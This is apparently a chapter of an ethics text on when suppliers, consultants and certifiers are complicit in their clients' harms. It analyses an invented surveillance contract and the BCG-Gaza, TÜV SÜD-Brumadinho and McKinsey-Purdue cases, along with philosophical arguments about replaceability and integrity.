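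The last column of the table shows whether the supplier keeps running the tool, which counting leaves out. A firm that hands over software to run on the ministry's servers decides once, while a firm that hosts the tool decides every day to keep it running. The host's latest decision may therefore come after officials have approved the searches, and even after the first arrests. Hosting also gives the firm the power to prevent harm by cutting off service, as Microsoft did with some cloud services to an Israeli military unit in 2025, so the firm can't use the excuse that events were out of its control.

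### Enabling, exacerbating and facilitating

Proximity concerns how the supplier's work is connected to the harm. An assessor also needs to know what difference the work made, and the International Commission of Jurists panel distinguished three kinds of contribution for this purpose.

A company enables an abuse if the abuse would not have happened without the company's help. The panel's example is an employer that identifies trade unionists to a security agency, which could not otherwise have found, tortured and killed them. The help need not be enough by itself. An attack on a village needs soldiers, weapons, vehicles, fuel and information about whom to attack, and a company that provides any one of these has enabled the attack.

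A company exacerbates an abuse if the wrongdoer would have acted anyway but the company's help leads to more kinds of abuse, more victims or worse injuries. Police who already torture detainees may injure them more seriously if a company sells them electric batons. A company facilitates an abuse if it makes the abuse easier to commit or changes how the wrongdoer commits it, even if the harm is no greater. The panel's example, which is close to the invented contract, is a government that already targets dissidents and buys more sophisticated software that lets it target them more efficiently.

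The software firm might enable, facilitate and exacerbate harm. Suppose each of the 300 searches a year concerns a different person, and the police would have found 100 of those people anyway through informants and written requests to phone companies. The tool then enables the police to find the other 200. It facilitates the search for the first 100, whom the police now locate in minutes instead of weeks. If the location records also reveal whom an organiser has been meeting, and interrogators use this to press her harder, the tool exacerbates the harm to her.

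The labels also depend on how broadly the assessor describes the abuse. If the abuse is the arrest of one organiser who would otherwise have escaped notice, the tool enabled it. If it is the ministry's whole campaign against organisers, which would have gone ahead on a smaller scale, the tool exacerbated it by tripling the number of people found. The panel's wording favours the narrower description because it refers to contributions to *specific* abuses. A victim would also choose this description, and it prevents a firm from discounting the harm to 200 people because the campaign would have happened anyway.

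In each case, the panel compares what happened with what would have happened without the firm's help. It does not consider whether a rival would have supplied the product instead, because it holds that a company cannot defend itself in law by saying another would have done the same work. Whether a likely rival should matter morally is a harder question.

Facilitation is the most doubtful of the three, because almost anything a ministry buys, even furniture, makes its work a little easier. The panel therefore requires the help to reach a sufficient level, and notes that international criminal law requires a substantial effect. It also distinguishes help that the wrongdoer uses directly in the abuse from help that builds up the wrongdoer's general capacity, such as revenue, roads or power stations. The second kind can still be serious. Diamond sales reportedly funded the Angolan rebel group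 UNITA in a war in which its forces systematically committed war crimes. But someone who accuses a buyer of those diamonds has to show how the money reached the crimes, which is much more to prove than if the accused company had lent the aircraft for an attack.

### What kind of service the supplier provides

The customer decides how to use general-purpose goods. A company that sells the ministry standard database software has not decided that anyone will use it to look up a journalist, and the software works equally well for managing pensions. Because the customer makes that choice, the seller is usually at some distance from the harm.

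Customising a product brings the supplier closer to the harm. The International Commission of Jurists panel imagined a computer company that modifies generic software so that a government can track and target a minority. The modification may make the abuse possible, and the company has to learn what the buyer wants in order to make it. Falun Gong practitioners accused Cisco of doing this kind of work in China. An official who uses such a tool to track a minority is using it as the supplier designed it to be used, so his decision does not separate the supplier from the harm as it would if he had misused a spreadsheet.

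Modifying a product brings the firm closer to the harm if the change makes the product better at the wrongful task in particular. If the firm adds a field to the ministry's tool that rejects any search without a judge's order, it makes abuse harder. Translating the menus into the local language makes the tool more useful to everyone, including the officers hunting organisers, but brings the firm hardly any closer to the harm they do. A simple check is whether an honest customer would have paid for the change.

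Consultants who plan a project often say that they only advise and the client decides. This is a reasonable defence if the client had several serious options and chose a bad one that the consultants had warned against. It is much weaker if the client adopts the plan as written. If a consultancy recommends which organisers the police should search for, the ministry only has to accept the list. Analysts and commanders may then take many separate actions, but they are carrying out the consultancy's plan.

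A plan that is never carried out harms nobody, whereas a supplier that runs an operation has staff present when the harm occurs. When a contractor's employee at the search desk types in the organiser's name, the organiser loses her privacy without any further choice by anyone else. The contractor is closer to the harm than the planner, though it may deserve less blame.

Certification differs from all of these because a certifier gives the client permission, or at least reassurance, rather than a tool or a plan. Regulators leave the site open, insurers cover it, and workers go in because they rely on the certificate. A wrong certificate does harm by removing a safeguard that would have protected these people. How close the certifier was to the harm therefore depends on what the regulators, insurers and workers would have done if it had refused to sign. The certifier can be close to the harm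 even if it never touched the thing that failed.

Customisation and planning usually count for more than general supply because they make the harm depend less on other people's choices. This is only a presumption, since a general-purpose product supplied to someone about to use it for murder can matter more than a customised one that the client never uses.

### Neutral business assistance

A supplier that changes nothing for its client is difficult to judge. Neutral business assistance means ordinary goods or services, sold on ordinary terms, that help someone commit a crime. For example, an electricity company may supply the ministry at the standard tariff, and its power may run the servers that the police use to search for journalists. The searches would stop without electricity, so the company might have enabled them under the panel's definition. It may also know about them from press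 reports.

A supplier can knowingly help a harmful project without being complicit, but the fact that a sale is ordinary business does not rule complicity out. If all knowing help counted, the electricity company, the caterer and the firm that services the lifts would have a case to answer for every abuse in the building, and each would have to investigate its customers as an arms dealer should. A blanket exemption for ordinary business would have excused Bruno Tesch, whose normal trade was selling Zyklon B, a widely used insecticide, and whose company supplied it to Auschwitz. A British military court convicted him of war crimes because it found that he had gone on supplying ever larger quantities after learning that the SS was killing people with it.

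The panel fairly firmly favoured liability, holding that a legitimate business activity does not protect a company if the causal link and the knowledge are present. It accepted that courts may hesitate over generic goods, because their misuse seems to lie beyond the seller's control, but thought they should hesitate much less once the seller knows that abuse is likely. It also listed circumstances in which courts may scrutinize a sale more closely, such as unusual features of the sale, a customer whose practices are known, and inherently dangerous goods.

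Knowledge alone can't be the test, because the electricity company has it too. But the company's service has no particular connection to the wrong. Its power helps the searches only as it helps everything else the ministry does, and many free choices come between supplying the power and making an arrest. Tesch's product was used directly in the killing, and he delivered far more than pest control could have required. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission drew a similar line when it considered apartheid. It treated banks that provided covert credit cards for repressive security operations as seriously involved, but not companies that built houses for state employees. Credit cards are as ordinary a product as houses, but the covert purpose of these cards connected them directly to repression.

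There are also good reasons to leave some room for neutral business. People need to be able to buy bread, power and medical care without proving their good character to each seller, and the same ministry that jails reporters may run the ambulance service. A small shop cannot investigate its customers. These reasons are strongest for goods that everyone needs, and they do little to justify selling surveillance software.

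Whether a sale counts as "ordinary" should depend on whether it would make equal sense if the client had no wrongful project, not simply on how common such sales are. If twenty vendors sell tools for tracking dissidents, each can honestly say that it offers the standard product at the market price, but a harmful trade should not count as innocent because it has grown. The electricity contract would make equal sense without the wrongful project. So would the sale of the invented search tool for finding murder suspects, which gives the firm some claim to be neutral at the start. The firm loses that claim if it adds a feature for mapping protest groups, increases capacity when the ministry begins a round of arrests, or sends an engineer to help when a search for a journalist fails.

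Even at the start, the firm's claim is weaker than the electricity company's, because the wrongful searches rely on the one thing the tool does. Since the tool has a specific effect, even though it has many uses, an assessor should place the firm closer to the harm than a seller of databases, but not as close as a firm that built a watch list to order.

### Boston Consulting Group and Gaza

Staff at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), an American management consultancy, helped to establish the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which had American and Israeli backing and began distributing food in Gaza in May 2025 outside the UN's aid system. Some of them also worked on plans for postwar Gaza, including the cost of moving Palestinians out.

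BCG (2025) said in June 2025 that two partners had led an American team that gave the aid organisation free support from October 2024. It said the partners had failed to disclose the full nature of the work and had then done more work without authorisation. BCG said it had removed both partners and stopped the work, and would take no payment for any of it. In July it added that the lead partner on the reconstruction work had been "categorically told not to" do it, and had run it secretly without the firm's approval.

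The Financial Times described a larger project in *BCG modelled plan to 'relocate' Palestinians from Gaza* (2025). It reported that more than a dozen staff worked on the project over seven months, that the contracted work was worth more than $4 million, and that senior people at the firm had discussed it. The team's financial model for rebuilding Gaza included a scenario in which more than 500,000 people would leave with relocation packages worth $9,000 each, about $5 billion in all. BCG replied that media reports had misrepresented its role. The two accounts conflict over how much the firm's leaders knew. They conflict less over money, since a firm can agree a fee and later refuse to collect it. BCG wrote to a House of Commons sub-committee about its activities concerning Gaza on 22 July 2025, and UK Parliament's *Letter from Boston Consulting Group relating to activities concerning Gaza*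 (2025) lists the letter as published two days later.

The two pieces of work need separate causal chains because they lead to different harms. The UN human rights office counted 859 people killed near the foundation's sites while trying to get food between 27 May and 31 July 2025, and attributed most of the killings of food-seekers in that period to Israeli forces. The foundation disputed such figures. At least two free choices lay between a consultant who helped to set up the foundation and a person shot near one of its sites: someone decided where and how to hand out the food, and a soldier decided to fire. The first choice may add little distance. If the consultants recommended a few large sites that people could reach only by walking past soldiers, the managers who opened those sites were following the plan. If the consultants only registered the organisation and drew up its budget,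 others chose the sites. BCG has said it helped to "establish" the organisation, which could mean either.

The relocation model was further from any injury. A government would have had to adopt the scheme, somebody find $5 billion, other countries admit the people, and officials or soldiers pressure those who wanted to stay. A cost estimate doesn't commit anyone to a scheme, and sometimes it leads people to drop a bad one. But a price per person also helps turn a vague proposal into something a government can budget for, and this model was built specifically for relocation. If someone carries out such a scheme using their figures, the modellers will have been among its planners from the beginning. They are not complicit in a displacement if nobody carries one out, although they may still have been wrong to help plan it.

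BCG's claim that the partners evaded its controls does not make its work on either project more distant from the harm. The firm dealt with its client through these partners, and whether head office had approved the work makes no difference to a Gazan. The claim does affect who inside the firm deserves blame. If the lead partner defied a clear order, the firm's failure was one of supervision, at least for the reconstruction work. The excuse covers less of the foundation work, which by BCG's own account began as support from a BCG team and only later went beyond what the firm had authorised. Engagement letters, approval records and staff timesheets would do more to settle this dispute than further press statements.

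### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam owned by Vale, a Brazilian mining company, collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in south-eastern Brazil, and released a flood of mining waste. At least 270 people died, and organisations working with the bereaved count 272. A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified the dam as stable four months earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021).

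TÜV SÜD's inspectors did not build the dam or run the mine, and the dam would presumably have been just as weak if they had refused to sign, so their contribution looks slight if the harm is the collapse. The people suing the company in Munich therefore describe the harm as the deaths. As Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter* reports, they argue that if the inspectors had withheld the declaration of stability, the authorities would have evacuated communities and people would not have gone into the mine. On that account, the declaration enabled the deaths without affecting the dam. The only important choice others made after it was Vale's decision to carry on as before, and the declaration was a reason for that decision.

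TÜV SÜD's defence would place its work further from the harm. The company has argued that the declaration described the dam's condition at the time the inspectors sent it to Vale, and that the accompanying report advised against activities including drilling, using heavy machinery and setting off explosives. It pointed to statements before a Brazilian Senate inquiry that there had been detonations near the dam on the day it broke. If Vale ignored the warning and an explosion brought down the dam, Vale made an independent choice against the inspectors' express advice. This would be a substantial defence, but it depends on what caused the collapse. Critics could also reply that a dam at a working mine is not stable enough to protect the people living below it if it can't withstand machinery or blasting.

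TÜV SÜD has also maintained that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. That may matter a great deal in court, but it does not affect how close the company's work was to the harm, because a lawful certificate can reassure people as effectively as an unlawful one.

The claimants also say that the inspectors certified an unsafe dam because they feared losing Vale as a client. If a court accepts this, the case would show a weakness in certification that the other services do not share to the same degree. The client pays the certifier, but workers and neighbours who have no contract with the certifier depend on its independence.

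In the Munich case, the defendant is the German parent company but a subsidiary signed the certificate, which adds a link between the defendant and the harm. KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026) reports that the court is now examining whether the parent bears responsibility for what happened in Brazil. Much depends on one German engineer, and the judges want to know what data he had and whether he could have judged from it that the dam would hold. Knauth (2026), in *Unfall*, reported that a Brazilian engineer testified on 2 December 2026 that colleagues had regarded the German as something like a superior. The claimants' lawyer said that Brazilian staff had doubts and showed the German engineer a presentation, and that the decision to certify followed immediately. If that is right, an employee of the parent was present at the most important decision,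 and the subsidiary's separate legal identity creates hardly any moral distance.

No court has yet decided the matter. About 1,500 claimants are seeking more than €600 million. An attempted settlement failed in 2021, and the court has another hearing on 10 December 2026. Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. In *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supported the original criminal complaint, criticises the prosecutors for not having brought charges when the time limit expires in January 2029.

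In Brazil, a criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD staff began in February 2026. Three TÜV SÜD engineers and a Vale engineer asked the Superior Court of Justice to end the proceedings, which include charges of intentional homicide (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho*). The court refused on 16 June, so the hearings can continue (Carneiro, 2026, *Tragédia de Brumadinho*). Earlier that month, it also reopened the case against Vale's former president, Fábio Schvartsman. Prosecutors are pursuing the people who ran the mine and the people who certified its dam in the same proceedings, and a finding against one group would not clear the other.

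## Deciding what the supplier knew or should have known

The Munich judges want to know what data one engineer had because being close to a harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. An engineer who certifies a dam because he trusts forged measurements is as close to the deaths as one who ignores genuine measurements, but he deserves far less blame. The test of foreseeability is whether the supplier knew, or would have known with reasonable care, that its work would serve a wrong.

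### Five states of mind

The table applies five possible states of mind to the invented contract.

| State of mind | What it means | At the software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The supplier wants the wrong to happen | The sales team wants the police to catch organisers |
| Actual knowledge | The supplier knows its work will serve the wrong but does not want it to | The directors read the report, believe it and sign |
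| Wilful blindness | The supplier suspects a wrong and avoids confirming it | A director hears about the report and tells staff to keep it from the board |
| Culpable ignorance | The supplier does not know, but reasonable care would have told it | Nobody looks up the ministry before signing |
| Blameless ignorance | The supplier does not know, and reasonable care would not have told it | The directors check thoroughly, but the ministry has hidden its plans and no report exists |

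Like Devlin's gun seller, a supplier can be complicit without wanting anyone to suffer, so the harder cases depend on what it knew.

The director who avoids a report because he expects bad news, and keeps it from the board, is hardly better than one who reads it and signs. He also deprives his colleagues of the chance to object. The International Commission of Jurists panel warned that a policy of not asking increases a company's legal risk. In a civil case, choosing not to find something out is no defence if a careful company would have found it out. Criminal courts more often require actual knowledge, but they can infer it from the circumstances. Friedrich Flick, a German industrialist, gave large sums to the head of the SS. Few people knew that the SS was a criminal organisation when he began attending its fund-raising dinners in the 1930s, but he kept giving long after its crimes were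 common knowledge, and a court convicted him after the war.

Courts can also infer knowledge from evidence such as a campaign group's warning, an order far larger than any lawful use would need, or the seniority of the person who claims not to have known.

Whether ignorance is culpable depends on how much checking we can reasonably expect. The "reasonable person" of civil law is a responsible and careful member of society, not an average one, so a firm cannot excuse itself by showing that its competitors never check either. The firm's wrong is its failure to look, which is worse if looking would have been easy and the possible harm was grave. It is a serious lapse to sell a tracking tool to a ministry without searching for the ministry's name online, but probably not to sell one without sending investigators to its police stations.

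### What the supplier has to know about

Lepora and Goodin's test covers knowledge of the wrong and knowledge of the contribution, and a company can have one without the other. The ministry's payroll supplier may know that the police jail journalists but reasonably think that its software plays no part, so it needs to ask what its product does. Engineers at the software firm may know that the police used their tool to find a particular man but believe that he is a murder suspect when he is a reporter, so they need to ask who he is.

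Neither excuse helps a director who knows all the facts but thinks reporters deserve prison. He is mistaken about right and wrong, and it would be odd if worse values made him less responsible.

A supplier can be responsible without foreseeing the details of the harm. According to the panel, international criminal law does not require a company to know exactly which crime the offender is committing if it knows it is contributing to one of a group of crimes. Civil law covers harm that was a reasonably foreseeable result. If a company gives security forces information about trade unionists, and violence against them is foreseeable, it does not matter that nobody predicted torture specifically. The software firm could therefore be responsible for the beating of the organiser if the police had a reputation for mistreating detainees, even if the published report mentioned only searches. If the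 police had never mistreated detainees before, it would be fairer to hold the firm responsible only for the surveillance and the arrest.

### How evidence changes what is foreseeable

Suppose that the report has not yet appeared, and the directors know only that the country has a mixed record on press freedom. They put the chance that the ministry will target journalists and organisers at 20%. They also think that a report like this one would have a 60% chance of appearing if the ministry had such plans, and a 5% chance if it did not. (These figures are also invented.) When the report comes out, the probability of misuse rises to

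(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75

If misuse means 300 wrongful searches a year, the directors should expect 225 after the report's publication, up from 60 before it. A firm that signed the day before publication took a risk it might be able to defend if it had made proper checks, but one that signed the day after knew that misuse was three times as likely as not. Signing earlier does not excuse the firm for the whole three years, because once its staff have read the report, they deliver every further update knowing what is in the report.

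The directors may have reasons to discount the report. If they believed false reports of this kind were common, and replaced the 5% with 50%, the probability of misuse would rise only to 23%. But they would have to look into the report's sources to justify the 50%.

At the estimated misuse rate of 3%, a single search has a 97% chance of being legitimate, but the directors are approving thousands of searches. The chance that at least one of *n* independent searches is wrongful is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which passes 50% at 23 searches and reaches about 95% at 100. The police would make about 27 searches a day, so the first wrongful one would more likely than not happen on the first day.

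This conclusion would hold even if the true rate were a hundred times lower than the report's. At 0.03%, there would still be a 95% chance of at least one wrongful search in the first year.

Real searches are not independent, because police may look for organisers in bursts, perhaps before an election. That could delay the first wrongful search, but the expected number would still be 300 a year. The calculation also assumes that the ministry will misuse the tool. If the directors think there is a 75% chance of that, they should put the chance of at least one wrongful search at about 75% too, however many searches there are. They should not treat the harm as remote just because they cannot say who the victims will be.

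### Red flags and export rules

In September 2020 the US State Department published guidance for American companies that sell products or services with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments, or to private buyers close to them. The American export-control agency was still referring exporters to this guidance three years later (BIS, 2023). The table summarises the checks most relevant here, as described in Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020).

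| Check | What the supplier examines | Examples of red flags |
|---|---|---|
| Client's record | The history of the particular agency, using official country reports, news and advice from NGOs | The agency has misused similar products, or the state detains journalists for their work |
| End user | Who will really use the product, including the client's contractors | The named user is probably not the only one |
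| Requested features | Whether the product can collect or analyse sensitive data about identifiable people, and whether it is custom-made | The order would help build a type of system that others have used for abuse |
| Legal safeguards | Surveillance laws, independent oversight and how far officials follow the rules | The laws are vague or secret, or no independent judge oversees access to data |
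| Resale | Distributors, resellers and the risk that the product reaches an unauthorised user | The client has exported products to other abusive governments |

A red flag calls for further inquiry, but it doesn't by itself require the supplier to cancel the deal. Some flags are much better evidence than others. The State Department counts laws that require companies to store data inside the country as a red flag, but a government may adopt them for ordinary commercial reasons. An agency's past misuse of a similar tool is far more informative, because agencies that would use the new tool properly are much less likely to have such a record. The software firm should therefore spend most of its effort investigating the police unit that will run the searches, and less on the country's general reputation.

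The guidance also advises suppliers to repeat the checks before they renew a licence or take on new work for the client, and when political changes make misuse more likely.

Article 5 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on the EU's list of controlled goods. An exporter must notify its national authority if its checks make it "aware" that such an item is intended for use in connection with internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The authority then decides whether the export needs a licence.

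In its 2024 guidelines, the Council of the European Union said that an exporter is aware of intended misuse only if it has positive knowledge of it, and that the mere possibility of misuse is not enough. It added that an exporter must take steps to learn enough to assess the risk. Its red flags overlap with the American ones, but also include past unlawful use of the item against an EU citizen and marketing that mentions covert surveillance.

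The two parts of this test fit together awkwardly, because an exporter that investigates and finds proof must notify the authority, while one that investigates nothing has neglected its duty but does not obviously have positive knowledge. The software firm is in between, since a 75% chance of misuse is much more than a theoretical risk but may be less than positive knowledge. The firm would be wise to consult the authority anyway, because the authority can require a licence where an item only *may be* intended for repression.

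Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in October 2024 that this control had been little used so far, probably in part because exporters did not know how to apply it. Businesses had asked for practical examples and case studies, but the final guidelines contained no case studies. Being unsure whether it is "aware" in the legal sense does not make an exporter innocent, since a firm can lack positive knowledge and still be culpably ignorant.

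### When only part of the firm knows

People in the same firm know different things. A sales engineer may have heard officials discussing organisers while the directors have read only the contract. The directors can truthfully say that they didn't know, but the firm sent the engineer to find out what the client wanted. It cannot fairly use what he learned to improve its bid and then deny knowing the rest. If employees learn something at work that their job requires them to pass on, it seems right to treat the firm as knowing it. If they conceal it, as BCG says its partners did, the firm may really be ignorant, and an assessor should ask whether better supervision would have exposed them.

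Sometimes no one person at a firm knows enough to be suspicious. For example, an engineer knows that the ministry asked for searches without a warrant number, a lawyer has read the published report, and an account manager knows that the unit monitoring the press has ordered logins. Nobody at the firm knows what the tool is for, but an ordinary contract review would have brought the three facts together. The firm is culpable for its ignorance if it held no such review.

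A firm's structure can also keep information from the people who need it. The reasons may be good ones, such as client confidentiality or security rules for defence work. Capgemini's head office, for instance, had only limited information about its US unit. But a company that accepts such a barrier should give someone inside the restricted unit the authority to refuse work. If staff freely share client contacts across the barrier to win business, but not warnings about clients, confidentiality is a poor explanation for management's ignorance.

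### McKinsey and Purdue Pharma

McKinsey, an American management consultancy, did 75 projects between 2004 and 2019 for Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Purdue paid it about $93.5 million. In its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024) with the U.S. Department of Justice, McKinsey accepted a detailed statement of facts about this work as true, so there is an unusually full record of what the consultants knew and when.

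In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin by falsely marketing it as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. Purdue's president, general counsel and medical director also pleaded guilty. McKinsey's consultants had worked in a conference room near the offices of all three. McKinsey knew about the convictions and kept working for Purdue.

McKinsey then learned a good deal about how people abused the drug. In 2010 Purdue hired it to map abuse and diversion, the movement of a prescription drug into illegal use. Purdue gave the consultants its list of suspect prescribers, known as Region Zero, and its sales staff's reports about them, which the consultants called "a fascinating read". McKinsey judged the list incomplete and considered commercial data on individual doctors' prescriptions a better guide to where abuse was happening. The lead consultant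 remarked that relatively few doctors wrote a high proportion of the prescriptions, some of them "for unclear reasons".

That August, Purdue had replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush, and sales fell. In September 2011 it sent McKinsey a presentation showing that suspect doctors accounted for a disproportionate share of the drop. This suggested that some of the lost sales had gone to people who abused the drug. Purdue shelved the mapping project in March 2012.

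In May 2013 Purdue hired McKinsey to find ways to increase OxyContin revenue. McKinsey advised it to "turbocharge" sales by concentrating visits on the doctors likely to write the most additional prescriptions. McKinsey identified them using the same commercial data it had used to look for abuse. Some of these doctors were writing 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as similar colleagues. After accompanying a sales representative, one consultant noted that a pharmacist had a gun and was shaking, and that abuse was "definitely a huge issue". On 12 August another consultant circulated a *Los Angeles Times* article reporting that Purdue had kept profiting from doctors it suspected of supplying addicts and drug dealers. Eight days later McKinsey presented its plan for "Turbocharging the Sales Engine".

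According to the agreed facts, the targeting led to prescriptions that were unsafe and medically unnecessary, and the drugs were often diverted. McKinsey knew about OxyContin's dangers and its client's past conduct, and it knew that very heavy prescribing could be a sign of abuse. That looks like actual knowledge of the kind of harm its advice would increase, even if it didn't know which doctors were breaking the law. The U.S. Department of Justice accepted, for example, that a consultant who visited one practice in July 2013 may not have known that someone had reported its owner to the state medical board.

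The record is less clear about the doctors on the suspect list. According to the agreed facts, McKinsey did not know that these doctors were on Purdue's lists of doctors to visit. Yet in January 2014 one of its consultants passed on feedback to Purdue that the visit list "still contains region 0 prescribers". The next month Purdue's managers told McKinsey that they had removed every doctor whom the legal department had placed in Region Zero, so the consultants may have thought the problem was solved. But the managers also explained that reporting a doctor to the legal department did not remove the doctor from the visit list. McKinsey therefore knew that sales staff might still be visiting doctors whom their own colleagues had reported.

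McKinsey could not easily defend itself by claiming that one team studied abuse while another, unaware of it, advised on sales, because one senior partner worked on and supervised the Purdue projects throughout the relevant period. An episode in July 2013 also hints at wilful blindness. The Purdue lawyer who knew most about preventing abuse pointed out mistakes in McKinsey's data analysis, and a senior partner responded by complaining to Purdue's leaders that the lawyer was acting "outside the process".

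Confidentiality did not keep McKinsey's clients entirely separate either. McKinsey was also advising the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, on a system for monitoring the safety of medicines. In 2016 a consultant suggested telling Purdue about a colleague's work on that system, because the colleague's knowledge would be very useful to it "in opioids". McKinsey says its projects for the two clients did not conflict. But a firm willing to use what it learns from one client to win work from another should also be able to pass on a warning.

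In 2017 McKinsey proposed that Purdue pay health insurers a rebate for each customer who overdosed on OxyContin or developed an opioid use disorder. One version set the payment at $7,000. McKinsey estimated that the rebates for Purdue's seven largest insurance accounts would cost between $52.8 million and $123 million. Purdue did not adopt the idea, but the estimates show that McKinsey could foresee overdoses, even without knowing who would overdose.

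#### The settlement and the firm's own account

In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to resolve the criminal and civil investigations. Prosecutors charged its US company with conspiring to aid and abet the misbranding of prescription drugs, and with obstruction because a senior partner had deleted files about Purdue in 2018. Claims Journal (2024) identified the partner as Martin Elling and reported that he had agreed to a plea deal. Prosecutors have deferred the case against the firm for five years and will drop the charges if it keeps to the agreement, so no court has convicted it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey* describes this as the first time a management consultancy had faced criminal responsibility for advice that resulted in a client's crime.

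McKinsey (2024) apologised, saying it "should have appreciated the harm opioids were causing in our society" and should not have taken on the sales and marketing work. This is an admission of culpable ignorance. The facts McKinsey accepted are worse, because they show it knew about the dangers and its client's criminal record and chose to carry on. Even if no consultant grasped the full scale of the opioid crisis in 2013, they could have seen that sending salespeople to the heaviest prescribers was likely to get more pills to people who should not have had them.

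### The hindsight objection

Warning signs are easier to spot once people know how a project ended. Prosecutors had fifteen years of McKinsey's work to choose from, and they picked the emails that look worst now. OxyContin was a legal drug throughout, and some of the work looked responsible when McKinsey did it. The firm helped Purdue develop more rigorous tests of its harder-to-crush pill at a time when public health authorities wanted such drugs. In 2008 it drafted a safety plan for OxyContin that would have required prescribers to obtain a certificate. The plan the FDA approved in 2012 for all long-acting opioids did not require one.

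To avoid hindsight, an assessor should use only the evidence that the supplier could have had at the time. The International Commission of Jurists panel described the civil test as what a reasonable person would have known from "the information reasonably available at that time". For the 2013 sales advice, the assessor would have to ignore the later convictions of doctors and the 2017 rebate proposal, but could still consider the 2007 guilty pleas, the study of abuse and the newspaper article. Those are enough to show that the harm was foreseeable. The objection about hindsight is more persuasive for the work on the new pill, which McKinsey had reason to think would reduce abuse.

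Dating the evidence does not fully remove hindsight bias, because the assessor still chooses which documents matter. The assessor can reduce it further by giving the dated file to someone who doesn't know what happened and asking what they would have expected, and by looking at clients who set off similar warnings but turned out to be harmless. If nine out of ten such reports about the software firm's past clients had proved false, its directors would have had good reason to doubt this one.

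A supplier can make its decision easier to judge by recording, before it signs a contract, how likely it thinks misuse is and why. If a software firm records an estimate of 20% and its evidence, critics can later dispute the estimate. Without a record, the firm will find it hard to show that it considered the risk.

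## Asking whether the harm would happen anyway

Suppliers often defend a harmful contract by saying that someone else would take it if they refused. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Boris Johnson using this defence in 2016, when he was British foreign secretary. Members of Parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia after allegations that it had used British weapons for war crimes in Yemen. Johnson answered that "we would be vacating a space that would rapidly be filled" by less scrupulous countries. Andrew Fastow, the Enron chief financial officer who went to prison for helping to hide the company's losses, said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused. But he added that this did not excuse him, any more than it would excuse a murderer.

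The replaceability argument, as a supplier would make it, goes like this:

1. If this firm refuses the work, another firm will do it.
2. The harm will therefore be just as great whether or not this firm supplies.
3. Supplying is wrong only if it leads to more harm than refusing would.
4. So it is permissible for this firm to supply.

Critics can dispute the claim that the harm would happen anyway, or the assumption that this makes contributing to it permissible. Christensen argues in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that arms sales often leave an oppressive regime's victims worse off, contrary to what some politicians say. Others, such as Kutz, deny that an act has to make a difference to be wrong.

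The moral assumption is hard to accept without qualification. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, a paper that shaped the later debate, Glover (1975) observed that somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. If the argument that the harm would happen anyway excuses the arms dealer, it seems to excuse them too. Yet Glover, who himself judged acts mainly by their consequences, thought the argument very difficult for anyone with that view to refute.

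### Integrity

The philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known counterexample in 1973. George, a chemist with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George turns the job down, it will go to a man without such scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. If only consequences matter, George should obviously accept, because his family will have an income and the weapons will be developed more slowly.

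Williams thought George should refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves rather than for what we fail to stop others doing. He argued that a theory requiring George to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make this useful is an attack on his integrity.

Williams did not treat integrity as an absolute bar. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. MacAskill (2014) notes in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that Williams agreed Jim should probably shoot, but objected that utilitarians find the question too easy.

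Glover named this way of thinking after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave man lets the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that when someone keeps their hands clean in this way, other people usually suffer for it. He also suspected that because we admire the character of a person who cannot bring himself to shoot, we conclude too quickly that he was right not to.

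The appeal to integrity works better for an engineer at the software firm than for the firm. An engineer who has campaigned for press freedom would have to act against her own convictions to build the ministry's tool, whoever else might build it. A company has commitments only if it has adopted some, for instance in a published policy on surveillance, and many have none. MacAskill similarly argues that integrity gives a person no reason to refuse a job if they have no commitment against it, or if the commitment rests on a mistake. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than resigning would have.

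Even where the appeal to integrity succeeds, it is about the supplier. It gives the engineer a reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that her refusal would make a journalist safer.

### Harms that many people cause together

Sometimes a contribution seems to make no difference only because it is small. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, if a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of that harm.

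Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that adds an imperceptible amount of pain to each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in agony, but no torturer has made any of them feel noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act may be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

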